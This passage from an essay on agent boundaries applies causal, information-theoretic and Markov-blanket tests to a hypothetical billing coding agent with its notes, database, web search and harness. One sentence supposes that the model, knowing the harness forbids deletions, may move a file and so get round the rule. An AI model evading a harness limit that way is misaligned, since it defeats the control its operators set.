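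Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Nobody could meet these conditions for a whole coding agent, but the definition is still useful for thinking about one.

A thermostat is therefore not an agent by itself. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it as before. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the trained policy generally is not, because it no longer adapts.

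A language model's weights are just as fixed, but its output depends on what it reads. Suppose the company changes its test command, and the old one now skips the invoice tests. If the billing agent reads a warning about this, it can switch to the new command in the same session. In the next session, it can use the new command immediately if it recorded the change in its notes. Otherwise, it has to discover the change again. The system that adapts within a session may therefore consist of the model, its window and the harness, while the one that adapts from week to week also needs the notes. This role in adaptation is a better reason to include the notes than the agent's ability to rewrite them, and it does not apply to the billing code. But this reasoning goes beyond the procedure, which would label the choice of command a decision without identifying the components that produce it.

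### How the choice of variables changes the answer

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes. Their example has three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out only the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal. Each answer is reasonable because it describes part of what the designer did.

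The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In a common design for learning systems, a component called the actor chooses actions, and another called the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is to get a high score from the critic, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. A detailed model treats them as two agents, but a coarser one treats them as a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues warn against mixing the two models by including the actor without treating it as an agent. A modeller who did this would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence the world.

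The procedure makes a different error when a person and a robot assistant have exactly the same goal. It assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake and hope to correct. The billing agent and its subagent both work towards correct due dates, so the procedure might merge them, whereas Sutton and Barto's rule puts the subagent outside the main agent. But the procedure might also merge them with the programmer who reported the bug, who wants correct due dates too. A shared goal is therefore weak evidence that the subagent is part of the main agent.

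### Mutual manipulability

Unlike the procedure for discovering agents, mutual manipulability applies directly to parts. Carl Craver proposed it in 2007 to describe how neuroscientists work out which parts of the brain are involved in an ability. Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, uses it to ask whether parts of the body or the surroundings can belong to a cognitive process. The test has two halves:

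- changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole;
- engaging the whole in that behaviour changes the part.

Kaplan describes two experiments on monkeys' sense of touch. In the 1960s, Vernon Mountcastle and colleagues engaged the whole system by applying vibrations to monkeys' skin, and observed one part of it, neurons that fired in time with the vibrations. Thirty years later, Ranulfo Romo and colleagues trained monkeys to compare the frequencies of two vibrations. They then changed the part, by replacing one vibration with electrical stimulation of those neurons, and observed the whole system's performance, which was as good as before.

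Each half of the test excludes things that the other would let in. People reach less accurately when gravity is about twice or half its normal strength, but reaching does not change gravity, so gravity is a background condition. Blood flow in the brain responds to the behaviour without helping to produce it. It rises when a region becomes active, but only after a short delay, so Kaplan argues that suppressing just this delayed rise would not affect the task.

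Kaplan prefers mutual manipulability to Herbert Simon's proposal that a system ends where the interactions inside it are stronger than those with its surroundings. A toaster depends strongly on its electricity supply, but the generator is not part of the toaster. Mutual manipulability also partly answers Adams and Aizawa's objection that close interaction does not make something a part, because the test requires a particular pattern of effects in both directions.

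The test can include things outside the body. *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* (Gillett, Whyte and colleagues, 2022) discusses fish that get extra thrust from swirls of water shed by their own tails. Swimming creates the swirls, which point downstream and give thrust in the black surfperch, but mostly point sideways and give little in the bluegill sunfish. As for the effect of swirls on swimming, researchers found that fish placed among artificial swirls swam steadily with less muscle activity. This is only partial evidence that a fish's own swirls affect its swimming, since the experimenters made these swirls and the fish did not swim faster.

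### The objection about wholes and parts

An experiment on whether X affects Y must change Y only through X, because otherwise a change in Y isn't evidence that X affects it. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter pointed out that the second half of Craver's test seems to break this rule every time. A whole is made of its parts, so changing the whole always means changing at least some of its parts in the same act. Making the swirls is part of the fish's swimming, so an experimenter who gets the fish to swim changes both at once. Baumgartner and Wilutzky concluded that the test could not even show that parts of the brain belong to cognition.

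Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, responded by revising the test. They define the behaviour by its typical input and output. In one half of the test, the experimenter acts only on the input and observes the part while the output occurs. In the other half, the experimenter changes the part and observes the output, so neither half requires acting on the whole. A part belongs if it lies on the causal path between input and output.

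Gillett and colleagues apply the revised test to an experiment in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. The input was the pattern, the instructions and the signal to start, and the output was the copying. People often looked at the pattern before picking up a block and again before placing it, apparently to get the colour first and the position second. When they had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, copying took about three times as long. Eye movements therefore pass both halves of the test.

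Arm movements also pass the test, since people used their hands to move the blocks. Krickel therefore argues in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* that the test is not enough by itself. As Gillett and colleagues explain, Krickel would count only what passes under every reasonable choice of input and output. People could describe the pattern aloud without moving their arms, but they would still have to look at it. The same filter is useful for software. The billing agent needs its file-editing tool if the output is edited code, but not if the programmer only asks for an explanation of the bug. So the tool is not part of how the agent works out what is wrong.

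*Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that the revision removes the incoherence only by reducing the relation between part and whole to a causal chain. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, make a similar complaint and add that the revised test gives no way to tell what is not a part. This matters for AI agents because a web page that the agent reads during a task also lies on the path from request to edit. Gillett and colleagues also require that the candidate already be located within the system. They say this does not beg the question, because many things located in a system are not working parts of it. That defence is fair for a neuron in a brain, but for a web page on someone else's server, whether it is located within the system is much of what we are trying to find out.

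### The two-way test on the billing agent

The company could try the revised test on a copy of its system. The input is the request to correct due dates for invoices issued on 29 February, and the output is the edited code. The table gives the expected results, with two columns for the second half of the test because the company can observe either what a component contains or when the agent uses it.

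| Component | Change it and observe the edit | Give the task and observe its contents | Give the task and observe its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file | With a false reminder about the test setting, the agent may run the tests wrongly and keep a bad edit | A new line appears, but only after the edit | The harness loads the top of the file whatever the task |
| Company database | If the payment terms change from 30 days to 45, the due dates in the edit should change too | No change, because the agent can only read it | The agent sends queries about payment terms |
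| Web search | With an altered copy of the date library's manual, the agent may call the wrong function | The manual stays the same | The agent searches for the manual |

All three components probably pass the first half. The company should replace a line of the notes instead of deleting the file, because the agent might react simply to the file being missing. It should also repeat the task with nothing changed, as Kang and colleagues did.

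The second half depends on what one observes. If one observes contents, none of the three passes within this session. The agent adds to its notes after making the edit, so the new line comes too late to affect that edit, like the delayed rise in blood flow. Over a week, however, the input is all the week's requests and the output is all the week's edits. A line the agent writes because of Monday's task can change what it does on Friday, so the notes now lie between input and output. The database and the manual still do not change.

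The results almost reverse if we measure how each store is used instead of what it contains. The agent consults the database and the web when the task calls for it, while the harness loads the notes every time. Contents are the better thing to observe, because a store contributes by holding information. Neuroscientists usually record activity, which might seem closer to use, but activity is how a neuron contributes. If being consulted were enough, a library book would become part of any reader who opened it. The notes therefore do better than the database and the web in the week-long test when we compare contents.

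Kaplan presents mutual manipulability as sufficient evidence that something is a part, but warns that failing the test does not show that it isn't one, so the test does not prove that the other two are outside. The heart and lungs are a clearer case. Kaplan excludes them from the mechanism by which people recognise objects because stopping them prevents recognition but stimulating them does not alter it. The same comparison excludes the agent's power supply.

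### Control by the model and control by the harness

Control of the agent's notes is divided between the model and the harness. The model decides what to write, but the harness writes it to the file and later loads the top of that file, whether or not the model would have requested it. With the database, the model also decides when to read it.

If the agent is only the model, its tools are like the robot's motors. The model writes a call, but the harness determines whether it runs, and the notes arrive in the context window like readings from a sensor. If the agent is the model and harness together, the agent loads the notes itself, and a rule against deleting files is one of its own limits.

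Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar arrangement, in which a person can override an agent's actions. They use one variable for the action the agent chooses and another for the action that takes place. An optimal agent that knows how the overriding works will take it into account when choosing. For the billing agent, the first variable is the tool call that the model writes and the second is what the harness runs. If the model's input includes the harness's rule against deletions, the model may move a file instead of trying to delete it. The rule does not adapt to the model's behaviour unless a developer rewrites it. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, this harness therefore resembles the thermostat, in that it controls what happens but is an agent only in combination with the people who design it. A harness that used a second model to approve each call might count as an agent on its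 own.

Two experiments can separate the two kinds of control. In one, the company keeps the harness fixed, replaces some of the model's tool calls at random, and records which components respond. In the other, it replays the same model outputs through a harness with different rules. Ordinary logs are less reliable. If each bug report prompts the agent to update its notes and a clerk to update the database, both will change at about the same time, although the agent controls only the notes.

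The first experiment should show that the contents of the notes depend on the model's calls, and the second that whether they are loaded back into the context window depends on the harness. If a developer turned off automatic loading, the file would stay the same, but the notes would affect the next session only if the model opened them.

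## Theory: tests of prediction

Tests of prediction can start from an ordinary record of how every component changed over time, whereas experiments on control require someone to decide beforehand which components to disturb. The aim is to find a group of components whose present state predicts the group's next state, with only slight improvement from adding information about anything outside it.

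Biologists can't rely on skins and membranes to identify individuals. Most ants in a colony never reproduce and all of them are physically separate, yet the colony adapts as a whole. A virus keeps a lasting identity but cannot copy itself without a host cell. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) describes a procedure that visitors to another planet could use to pick out living individuals without knowing what life there looks like. It defines individuals by how well they carry information from their past into their future. The definition doesn't mention cells or genes, so it can also apply to software.

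### Autonomy and closure

An observer first divides the components into a system S and its environment E, and records the state of both at regular steps. *Autonomy* is the number of bits that the system's present state gives about its next state:

A* = I(S_next; S_now).

*Non-closure* is the number of bits that the environment adds for someone who already knows the system's present state:

nC = I(S_next; E_now | S_now).

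Together they make up all the information that the system and its environment contain about the system's next state. If nC is zero, the system is *informationally closed*, and looking at the environment does not improve an observer's forecast of it. Krakauer and colleagues suspect that a high nC means the observer has chosen the wrong unit.

A closed system may still depend on its environment. Closure means only that whatever the environment will contribute next can be predicted from the system's own state, so observing the environment as well would not improve the prediction.

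A* gives the system credit for any information that it shares with its environment. One can also credit the environment first and ask what the system adds:

A = I(S_next; S_now | E_now).

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) apply these measures to different kinds of individual in *The information theory of individuality*, the later, published version of the theory. Organisms score high on A* because they contain a lot of information, including information about their environment. The paper's "colonial individuals", such as many microbes, score high on A because they regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings. For an extreme example, suppose a system's next bit depends only on whether its present bit matches the environment's. If both present bits are random, neither alone helps predict the next bit, so A* is zero, but together they determine it, so A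 is one.

### Growing the boundary

To find a boundary, the observer starts with a small system and enlarges it:

1. Calculate A* and nC for the current system.
2. Move one component, X, from the environment into the system and calculate both again.
3. Keep X if autonomy has risen and non-closure has fallen.
4. Continue until adding components no longer improves the prediction.

For example, adding an animal's metabolism to a description of its movements should improve predictions of what it does next, but adding a second animal's limbs probably won't.

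With R for what remains of the environment after X has moved, the new non-closure is

nC_new = nC − I(S_next; X_now | S_now) + I(X_next; R_now | S_now, X_now, S_next).

The subtracted term is the information that used to flow into the system from X and is now internal. The added term is the information that flows into X from whatever is still outside. That flow existed before, but it did not count while X was part of the environment.

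Suppose X is the billing agent's notes file. The first term is the information the notes contain about the agent's next session that the agent's own state does not. The second is mostly the information programmers add when they edit the file. Including the notes makes the system more closed if the first term is larger than the second.

An observer cannot decide where to draw the boundary from autonomy alone. A larger system has more to predict and more to predict it from, so neither A* nor A ever falls when the system grows. Krakauer and colleagues say that a precise boundary would require a penalty on size, but they do not choose one.

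Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, adjusted A* for the size of the group. They simulated ecosystems in which species reproduce, mutate and affect each other's survival, then compared single species with groups of various sizes. Groups of five or six species scored highest at mutation rates up to 0.03. The highest-scoring size fell to three at 0.04, and to one at 0.042 and 0.045. Above about 0.05, no stable populations formed. Changing only the mutation rate therefore changed the most self-predicting unit from a group to a single species.

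### Three one-bit systems

Very small systems show what these measures can and cannot detect. In each example below, a controller holds one bit and replaces it at every step with the bit in some other component. Coin tosses set the starting bits in each of many hypothetical runs.

In the first system, the other component is a notebook, and it and the controller swap bits at every step. The controller's next bit comes from the notebook, so its present bit doesn't help predict it. For the controller alone, then, A* = 0 and nC = 1. If we treat the two as one system, their present bits determine both of their next bits, so A* = 2. Nothing outside affects them, and the formula gives nC = 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The notebook belongs in the system on both measures. The billing agent's notes file is somewhat like the notebook, because the agent writes to it and later reads it back.

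If we replace the notebook with a feed that receives a fresh random bit from an outside source at every step, like a web page of breaking news, the controller alone again has A* = 0 and nC = 1. Adding the feed raises A* to 1, because the feed's present bit is the controller's next bit. But the feed's own next bit comes from the source, so nC stays at 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and the system is no more closed than before.

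An observer who relied on A* would include the feed, then the source, then whatever supplies the source, because each addition raises A* by one bit. A penalty for size might not prevent this. For example, A* divided by the number of components still rises from zero to one half when the feed joins the controller. Non-closure is more informative because it shows that each addition only moves the dependence on the outside one link further back.

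Finally, suppose the controller copies a reference store whose bit never changes. After one step the two bits match, and from then on the controller's present bit predicts its next one perfectly. The controller alone has A* = 1 and nC = 0. Adding the store changes neither number, because the store's bit duplicates one the observer already knows, so the procedure leaves the store outside. Yet flipping the store's bit changes everything the controller does afterwards, while flipping the controller's bit has no lasting effect, because the controller copies the store again at the next step. The billing agent depends on the company database in a similar way when the payment terms stay the same for years.

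The interval between observations also matters, as Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge. If an observer looks at the controller and notebook only at every second step, each bit is back where it started. The controller then seems to be closed by itself, and the notebook seems unnecessary. An observer who records every step can avoid this mistake by looking further back, because the controller's next bit always equals its previous one, even though its present bit does not help predict it. Krakauer and colleagues prove that a closed system's past cannot predict anything about its future that its present does not, so any such information must have passed through the environment in between.

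### Why the components must be disturbed

No analysis of the undisturbed record can distinguish the reference store, which determines what the controller does, from a log that has no effect on it. Suppose the controller keeps its own bit and the log copies it. The record again shows two matching bits that never change, so A*, nC and A are the same as with the store. A is zero for the controller in both cases, because someone who knows the other component's bit learns nothing more from the controller's. A value of zero therefore doesn't show that the other component influences the controller.

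Krakauer and colleagues found a milder version of this in their own example, which has one unit for the system and another for an environment that influences it. When the environment was random, its strong influence on the system showed up as high non-closure. When the environment had a memory of its own, an equally strong influence could show up as high A* with low non-closure and low A. They describe the flow of information as having become internal to the system. That description is sensible for an organism that has adapted to a stable world, but it means that a system can seem more autonomous just because its surroundings are steadier. In the 2014 version, Krakauer and colleagues admit that an approach based on information "forfeits mechanism" in exchange for applying so widely.

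Setting each bit independently at random before the system takes a step solves this problem. The controller that copies the store now has A* = 0 and nC = 1, because its own bit no longer predicts what the controller will do. Adding the store gives A* = 1 and nC = 0. Adding the log to the controller that keeps its own bit still makes no difference. The notebook and feed give the same results as before, because their bits were already independent of the controller's.

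| Component next to the controller | A*, controller alone | nC, controller alone | A*, both together | nC, both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Random feed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed store, undisturbed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Log, undisturbed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed store, bits set at random | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Log, bits set at random | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The billing company could easily have this problem. Suppose the agent once looked up the payment terms and wrote in its notes that they were 30 days. The notes and the database have agreed ever since, so nobody can tell from logs of the agent's edits which one it follows. The terms have also never varied in the company's single record, so they have no uncertainty there and every information measure for them is zero.

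To find out, the company could make many copies of the system. In each copy, one coin toss would set the terms in the database to 30 or 45 days, and another would do the same for the note. The company would then see which value the edited code follows. But the database and the note would disagree in about half the copies, and the agent might notice the conflict and investigate, which it never has to do in its normal work. The result of such a test depends on which changes the experimenter makes, so the experimenter should report them with it.

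The feed and the fixed store are two ends of a scale. Suppose an outsider can flip the store's bit, and the observer counts the outsider's choices as part of the environment. With all bits set at random, the controller alone has nC = 1. Including the store lowers nC to zero if the outsider never flips the bit, and to about half a bit if the outsider flips it 11% of the time. If the outsider flips it half the time, the store is a random feed, and including it doesn't lower nC.

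By this test, a database of payment terms that rarely change is a better candidate for being part of the billing agent than a page of daily exchange rates. Unfortunately, the manual for the date library is an equally good candidate, and so is any other stable text that guides the agent's edits. The test identifies whatever an observer has to know to forecast the agent, whether or not the agent affects it in return.

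### Integrated information

Integrated information takes account of influence in both directions. It comes from a theory of consciousness, but it can also simply measure how much a system does as a whole that its parts would not do separately. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, use it to look for the boundary between an agent and its environment. They argue that correlations do not show how much the system and its environment each contribute, so they disturb the connections instead.

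To calculate the integrated information of a group of components, one divides the group in two, replaces the signals that cross the division with random noise, and measures how much this changes the system's later behaviour. One repeats this for every possible division, and the smallest change is the group's score. The boundary goes around the group with the highest score.

Because integrated information takes the smallest effect, a group with one loosely attached member scores low, however closely the other members work together. The controller and its reference store score zero because the controller sends nothing to the store, so blocking signals in that direction changes nothing. With the notebook, blocking the copying in either direction changes what happens next. Integrated information therefore excludes a store that the agent only reads, as mutual manipulability does when one compares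 contents.

Aguilera and Di Paolo apply the measure to a model with two infinitely large populations of units, each of which can take one of two values. One population is the agent, whose units influence each other with strength r. The other is the environment, whose units respond only to the agent. Each population influences the other with strength c. If a and e are the average values of the two populations, then

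a_next = tanh(½(ra + ce)) and e_next = tanh(ca),

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

When r + c² is less than 2, both averages settle at zero. Above 2, each population settles on a shared preference for one value. At this critical point the system is extremely sensitive to small changes, and integrated information grows without limit. Just above it, the score of the agent alone is proportional to r and the score of agent plus environment is proportional to c², with the same multiplier for both. Since r is close to 2 − c² there, the agent is the most integrated unit when c is less than 1, and agent plus environment is when c is greater than 1:

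- at c = 0.8, the agent's score is proportional to 1.36 and the combined score to 0.64;
- at c = 1.2, the agent's is proportional to 0.56 and the combined score to 1.44.

The agent's units affect their own future directly, through a loop of strength r, and through the environment, in a loop with two links of strength c. The boundary includes the environment when the second loop is stronger than the first.

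The same shift occurs in a second model, where the agent has separate regions for sensing and acting and the environment has its own internal connections. The agent remains the most integrated unit over a slightly wider range of settings in this model than in the first.

These populations of identical units are nothing like a coding agent, so the numerical results don't apply to one. Aguilera and Di Paolo used identical units because a system of any size has too many possible divisions for the full calculation to be practical unless the system is small. But the model does show that an agent's boundary can move without anyone adding or removing a component. Drawing the boundary around the most integrated unit may sometimes include things we would want to leave out. When the billing agent edits the code, runs the tests, reads the errors and edits again, it is in a tight loop with the code.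 If that loop is strong enough, the most integrated unit will include the code, even though the code is what the agent is working on. Sutton and Barto's rule had the same trouble separating an agent's memory from its work.

The result also depends on how the test treats everything outside the group. The standard theory replaces it with random noise. In a longer companion paper, *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018), Aguilera and Di Paolo found that this can produce false peaks away from the true critical point, so they let the surroundings operate normally. Similarly, a company testing how well its model and notes work together should probably leave the database and the web connected.

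### Markov blankets

Another approach is to define the boundary directly, as whatever separates the inside from the outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term *Markov blanket* in 1988 for a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from the rest. Once you know the state of the blanket, the outside tells you nothing more about the inside:

I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0.

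In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, a variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. The last group is necessary. For example, a test might fail because the billing agent made a bad edit or because the test server was broken. If you know that the test failed and then learn that the server was broken, a bad edit becomes less likely, so the edit's blanket has to include the state of the server.

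The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues proposed that Markov blankets are the boundaries of living things. On this view, a blanket has sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. The surface of a cell is a standard example. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy used the idea to argue that the mind ends where the senses deliver their signals and the nervous system sends commands to the body, a boundary that would exclude Otto's notebook.

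A similar argument would make the billing agent very small. At any one step, the text in the context window and the text the model produces form a blanket around the model's computation, and the notes file, the database and the web are outside it.

But the same agent has other blankets, including one around the model, the harness and the notes together. That blanket consists of what passes between them and everything else, such as search results, database queries and edits to the code, along with any changes programmers make to the notes. Clark makes this point about people in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*. Cells, organs and whole bodies all have blankets, and "no blanket or set of blankets is privileged in and of itself". Which of them matters depends on what one is trying to explain.

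Hohwy objects that the notebook would then be outside one boundary and inside another, which would give a single organism two overlapping agents. Clark replies that spectacles help determine what evidence reaches people while they wear them, but become one more thing in the world to look for if they are lost. He concludes that we should identify an agent with a process that keeps redrawing its boundary, not with any one boundary. A caterpillar turning into a butterfly is a dramatic example, since no single arrangement of Markov blankets lasts through the insect's life.

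Hohwy also doubts that a notebook does the right kind of work, because it does not predict anything. Clark answers that a part can be inert and still contribute to a living system. Some birds, for example, swallow stones that do nothing by themselves but help keep the bird alive by grinding up its food. Clark's answer bears on the worry, based on Rupert's measure, that a notes file may be too passive to count as a mechanism.

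If Clark is right, finding a blanket does not settle what belongs to the agent, and Clark accepts this. On whether a person's facial expressions are part of how they understand emotional language, Clark says that restating the question in terms of blankets "goes no way at all towards providing an answer".

### A modelling device or a physical edge

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues make a more basic criticism. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. They accept Pearl blankets as a useful statistical tool, but accuse Friston and others of moving from these to Friston blankets without justification.

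They argue, in part, that one has to choose an inside before finding its blanket. In Friston's simulation of a soup of particles, a membrane-like boundary seemed to form by itself around a core of particles. But to find that boundary, Friston first selected the eight most densely connected particles as the inside, then traced the particles linked to them. A different choice would have produced a different blanket. The analysis also counted only electrochemical influences between particles, although the simulation included mechanical forces.

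Bruineberg and colleagues also show that a blanket can contain things that clearly belong outside. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord make the leg kick. A command from the patient's brain can activate the same neurons. If the brain's command is the inside, its blanket includes the spinal neurons, because they are its effect, and the hammer, because it is another cause of that effect. The same problem arises if the spinal neurons are the inside. Their effect is the leg's movement, which somebody else could also cause by kicking the leg, so the blanket would include that person's kick. The test server was in the blanket of the billing agent's edit for the same reason, though few people would call it part of the agent's surface.

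Their other argument is that if the boundary lies at the last cause before the inside, a more detailed model can always include a later one. The last cause might be the hammer, the stretched tendon, the nerve signal or the chemicals at the final junction between nerve cells. For the billing agent, it might be the notes file, the text in the window or the numbers that the first layer of the neural network passes to the second.

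This criticism is right about what the mathematics can prove, but it is less of a problem for software because engineers can test whether a proposed blanket really screens off the inside. They can hold the text in the context window fixed, change the notes file, run the model many times, and see whether its outputs differ by more than chance. Logs are not a reliable substitute, because a blanket found in an undisturbed record has the same weakness as closure. In the record of the controller and its reference store, the controller's present bit seems to screen off its future from the store, even though the store determines that future. Even a blanket that passes the experiment may be only one of several. Beck and Ramstead (2025) defend the use of blankets but concede, in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, that finding one shows only a possible way to divide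 a system in two.

### Agents that move

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different difficulty, crediting it to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a model of the world has a variable for each small region of space at each moment. A blanket is a fixed set of these variables, but an agent may go to different places depending on what it observes. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, a summary of Demski's position, gives the example of a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions. If the boundary includes the regions along both paths, it contains empty air. If it includes only regions where the grasshopper is certain to be, it no longer contains the grasshopper after the hop. Seeing which way the grasshopper went does not help, because a blanket depends on the probabilities in the whole model, not on one outcome.

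To give the model a single variable for the grasshopper, wherever it is, the modeller must already know how to pick out the grasshopper. The modeller then doesn't need a Markov blanket to find it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Demski's definition was too narrow. A blanket can be any quantity calculated from the model's original variables, not just a fixed set of those variables, as long as the inside and outside are independent once you know it. The temperature of the grasshopper's surface is such a quantity, even though the surface may be in different places. Demski came to agree that the original argument had rested on an unnecessary assumption, and withdrew the argument.

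Demski pointed out that if a Markov blanket no longer has to match parts of a causal diagram, it may not distinguish an agent's inputs from its outputs, which a boundary for agents should do. Wentworth agreed that the simplest version of the theory still doesn't explain where the agent is.

Beck and Ramstead offer a partial solution. Their program takes measurements of many small elements and labels each element as part of an object's interior, boundary or environment. The labels can change over time, and the program favours the labelling that gives the simplest account of how the elements move. In tests, it sensibly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, a simulated cell and a Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a row of hanging balls passes on a knock. The fuse is a good test because the flame keeps moving into new material. Friston had earlier said that a candle flame could not have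 a Markov blanket because its surface loses molecules too quickly.

These are simple physical systems, and the program favors simple descriptions, which is a choice about what makes a good boundary. But labels that can change would suit software, because software is easily moved between machines. If the company transfers the billing agent to another server, a boundary defined by the old server's disk no longer contains the agent. A boundary defined by function, such as "whichever file the harness loads as notes", moves with the agent.

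Beck and Ramstead also use boundaries to classify objects. Two objects are of the same type if the same patterns of influence cross their boundaries in a given environment, whatever is inside. Suppose one billing agent has the reminder about the test setting in its notes, and another has it in its weights from training. If the boundary includes the notes, and the two agents make the same queries and edits, they are of the same type. If the boundary includes only the model, they are of different types, because only the first model has to read the reminder.

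## Measuring how much memory the surroundings carry

If a reminder about the test setting can sit either in a model's weights or in a notes file, one way to measure how much less the model has to store because of the file is to remove it and see how much larger the model must be to do equally well. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* with simple programs that learned to navigate a grid by trial and error.

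### Artifacts and shorter histories

Martin and colleagues call an observation an *artifact* if making it guarantees that the agent made some other observation earlier. In their example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading and unfolds it when she starts again. If she sees a folded corner, she must have seen the page unfolded earlier, so the folded corner is an artifact of the unfolded page. A line in the billing agent's notes could be an artifact of the failed test that prompted it, but only if nobody else can edit the file. Otherwise, a programmer might have written the line, and the agent may never have seen the test fail.

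Artifacts make part of an agent's history redundant. Let H be a history that contains an artifact and the earlier observation it guarantees, and let H′ be the same history without that earlier observation. By the rules of mutual information,

I(O_next; H) = I(O_next; H′) + I(O_next; O_earlier | H′).

The last term is zero because the artifact is still in H′ and determines the earlier observation. The shorter history therefore predicts the next observation as well as the full one. If a history has several artifacts that each guarantee a different observation, one observation can be removed for each artifact.

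The proof assumes that the artifact also determines when the earlier observation happened, which a folded corner alone does not do. The theorem covers only which entries in a record are redundant, not how large a learner has to be.

To measure how much memory an environment carries, Martin and colleagues define an *artifactless copy* of it. The copy has the same observations, actions, rewards and layout, but enough randomness that no observation guarantees that a particular earlier one occurred. A learner's capacity is the number of weights it can adjust. In the paper, a learner *externalises memory* if no learner of the same design and the same or smaller capacity does as well in the copy. Martin (2026), in a talk also called *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, added the condition that some larger learner does no better in the copy. The difference in capacity between the two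 learners measures the memory the environment carries.

### Learners in a grid

Each learner explored a grid of 13 by 13 squares, looking for a goal it could not see. Every square had its own faint pattern of speckles, and the learner saw a picture of the square it was on and the eight around it. Each time it reached the goal, it earned one point and returned to the same starting square, so its total reward was the number of times it reached the goal. In some versions, the experimenters drew a path on the floor.

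Most of the results come from linear learners, which score each of the four possible moves with a weighted sum of the pixels they receive. These learners had between 16 and 576 weights per move, one for each pixel, so the smaller learners also received less of the picture. Martin and colleagues also trained neural networks with two or three layers and between 4 and 32 units in each hidden layer. These networks all received the whole picture.

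They ran every condition thirty times from different random starting weights, then compared smaller learners that could see a path with larger ones that could not. They counted a saving if the smaller learners did better on average by a one-sided test at the 5% level, a result that chance alone would produce at most one time in twenty.

The version without a path is not strictly an artifactless copy, because every attempt starts from the same square. A learner that recognises any other square can be sure it has already seen the first one. The experiments therefore compare a grid with a drawing on the floor to a grid without one.

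The table gives the average number of times that linear learners reached the goal.

| What was on the floor | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path eight steps too long | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
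| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The learner's own fading path | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

In the first experiment, the shortest path made the most difference to the smallest learners. Learners with 16 weights and the path reached the goal more than three times as often as learners with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path carried at most 48 weights' worth of memory per move, which is 64 minus 16. But since the learners with 64 weights did so much worse, it would take more than 64 to make up for the missing path. Learners with 256 weights and no path did slightly better than those with 16 weights and the path. The path therefore probably replaces between 48 and 240 weights, and the experiment included too few sizes to give a narrower range.

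Some of this saving comes from the path making up for limited vision. The smallest learners see only 16 pixels in the middle of their own square, too few to tell 169 squares apart reliably, but a line through those pixels shows which way to go. The neural networks do not have this complication, and their gains were smaller. Networks with three layers and 16 units per hidden layer reached the goal 4,313 times with the shortest path and 3,658 times without it. Networks with twice as many units and no path reached it 4,179 times. The smaller networks with the path did at least as well as the larger ones without it, though a difference of that size could be chance.

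The second experiment used less helpful drawings. One path took eight more steps than necessary, a misleading one headed for the goal and then veered away, and a third followed a random walk. A fourth version had landmarks, such as a diamond and a ring, instead of a path. None of these helped the smallest learners much, and they did slightly worse with the random path than with nothing. Larger learners benefited. With 256 weights and the random path, they beat learners with 400 weights and no path. The misleading path helped the largest learners as much as the shortest path did. Since it does not lead to the goal, they can't simply have followed it, but they may have used it to tell similar squares apart. Martin and colleagues found no significant saving from the misleading path for neural networks, although networks of every size did better on average with it than with nothing.

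The third experiment is the closest to the billing agent's notes, because the learners left their own path. Each move marked a few pixels between the old square and the new one, and the marks faded at random. Learners got no reward for leaving marks or following them. Martin and colleagues used only linear learners, because their neural networks learn partly by replaying old experience and failed in a world that kept changing. The path raised average performance at every size, but only learners with 256 weights passed the test, by beating learners with 400 weights and no path.

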